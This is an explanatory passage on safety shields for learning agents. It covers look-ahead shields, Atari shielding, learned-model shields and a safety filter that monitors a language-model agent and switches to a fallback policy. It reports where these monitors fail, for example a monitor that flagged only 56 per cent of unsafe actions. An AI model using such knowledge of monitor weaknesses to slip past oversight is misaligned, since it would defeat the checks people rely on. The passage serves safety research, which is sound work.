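A *look-ahead shield* can protect a system while its policy is still learning. It blocks any proposed action that would make a violation within the next H steps unavoidable. In a deterministic system, the shield allows an action only if the next state lies in C(H − 1), the set of states from which the system can stay acceptable for H − 1 more steps.

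The shield is therefore a pointwise constraint of length H on another controller's actions. With H = 5, it lets the braking car coast too long, as the five-step planner did.

Shields originally had no horizon. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the classical construction, which treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The designer computes the *maximally permissive winning strategy*, which contains every action that lets the controller avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks all other actions. It is therefore a one-step constraint based on the maximum safe set, and it requires a model of the whole game.

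In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues had no such model for old video games, only an emulator to run them. They wrote 43 safety properties, such as not losing a life, and tested agents from five learning methods. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four held for every agent.

Their shield runs the emulator ahead for a fixed number of steps. It keeps the actions whose simulated continuations are all safe, then picks the one the agent rates highest. Looking ahead three steps was enough to fix every violated property they considered simple. The shields also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

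The benefit of a longer look-ahead depends on how long before a failure the last safe choice comes. In the game Assault, a player who fires too often loses a life when the gun overheats, but can prevent this by holding fire just before the gun would overheat. In Bowling, the player throws the ball hundreds of video frames before it misses every pin, so a three-step shield would detect the failure long after the player could have prevented it.

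Increasing H soon becomes impractical. An Atari controller has 18 possible actions, which gives 5,832 sequences of three actions, about 1.9 million of five and 3.6 trillion of ten. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) reports a similar problem for shields written as logical rules, where the size of the compiled rules and the time needed to evaluate them grew exponentially as the shield looked further ahead.

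### Looking further with a learned model

A learned model of the environment can greatly reduce the computation needed for each simulated step. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that *latent shielding*, an earlier method, looks 15 steps ahead by simulating a compressed version of the environment. Latent shielding follows the paths that learned policies would take instead of enumerating every sequence of actions.

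Errors in the model accumulate over the simulated steps, which limits the useful length of the simulation. The 2023 method therefore stops the simulation early and adds a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the danger beyond the last simulated state.

The critic serves the same purpose as a terminal set, and an overly optimistic critic has the same effect as a terminal set that contains lost states. A shield also needs an action to replace the one it blocks. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a separate backup policy to minimise expected safety costs, and uses it when the simulation predicts a violation. The protection then depends on a learned model, critic and backup policy, any of which can be wrong.

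When there are few states, dynamic programming can look much further ahead, because each extra step requires only one more pass over the states and the work grows in proportion to H. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a default look-ahead of 100 steps. The method estimates the environment's transition probabilities from experience and updates the estimates and the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, it makes pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. The shield's reliability depends on those assumptions early in training, when the learner has seen little of the environment.

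### A filter for language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built an infinite-horizon safety filter for agents that read text and choose actions with a language model. A margin function measures how far the world is from failure, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. The filter learns the smallest future margin under the best policy, which is the reachability function with its sign reversed.

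The agent does not observe the true state, so the filter works from a text encoding of recent observations and actions. If two situations produce the same text, the filter cannot tell them apart, even if only one of them is dangerous.

The filter derives both a monitor and a fallback policy from the learned safety value. The monitor estimates whether the fallback could still prevent failure after the proposed action. If it estimates that the fallback could not, the fallback acts instead. The monitor and fallback both come from one language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned in a simulator.

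In the main test, an agent steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles by choosing from a short list of actions. The fallback policy on its own reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs. A policy with access to the true state did so in 85.2 per cent, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, did so in 39.5 per cent with minimal reasoning and no training for the task.

A second comparison shows the effect of the horizon. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove alone. This combination did not substantially improve the agent's success rate, because the monitor often raised the alarm only after the vehicle could no longer avoid the obstacle.

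The one-step monitor without a recovery policy had the lowest failure rate of all, but its simulation stopped at each alarm. A real vehicle would keep moving, so the low rate does not show that this version would be safe on a road.

The infinite-horizon monitor was also too optimistic. It flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own fallback failed to keep the vehicle safe. The discounted equation used in training errs towards optimism, although errors in the learned values could have the same effect.

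In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total below $50. The trained filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of the filter's model succeeded from five, but a difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

In a third test, the filter gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. It raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent for a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent. The filter's prompt already contained the correct steering action, which a separate program calculated from the true state, so the test measured how well the filter could persuade the driver without requiring it to find the safe action. Pandya and colleagues note that training such a filter requires a simulator that reports safety outcomes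 reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents still lack.
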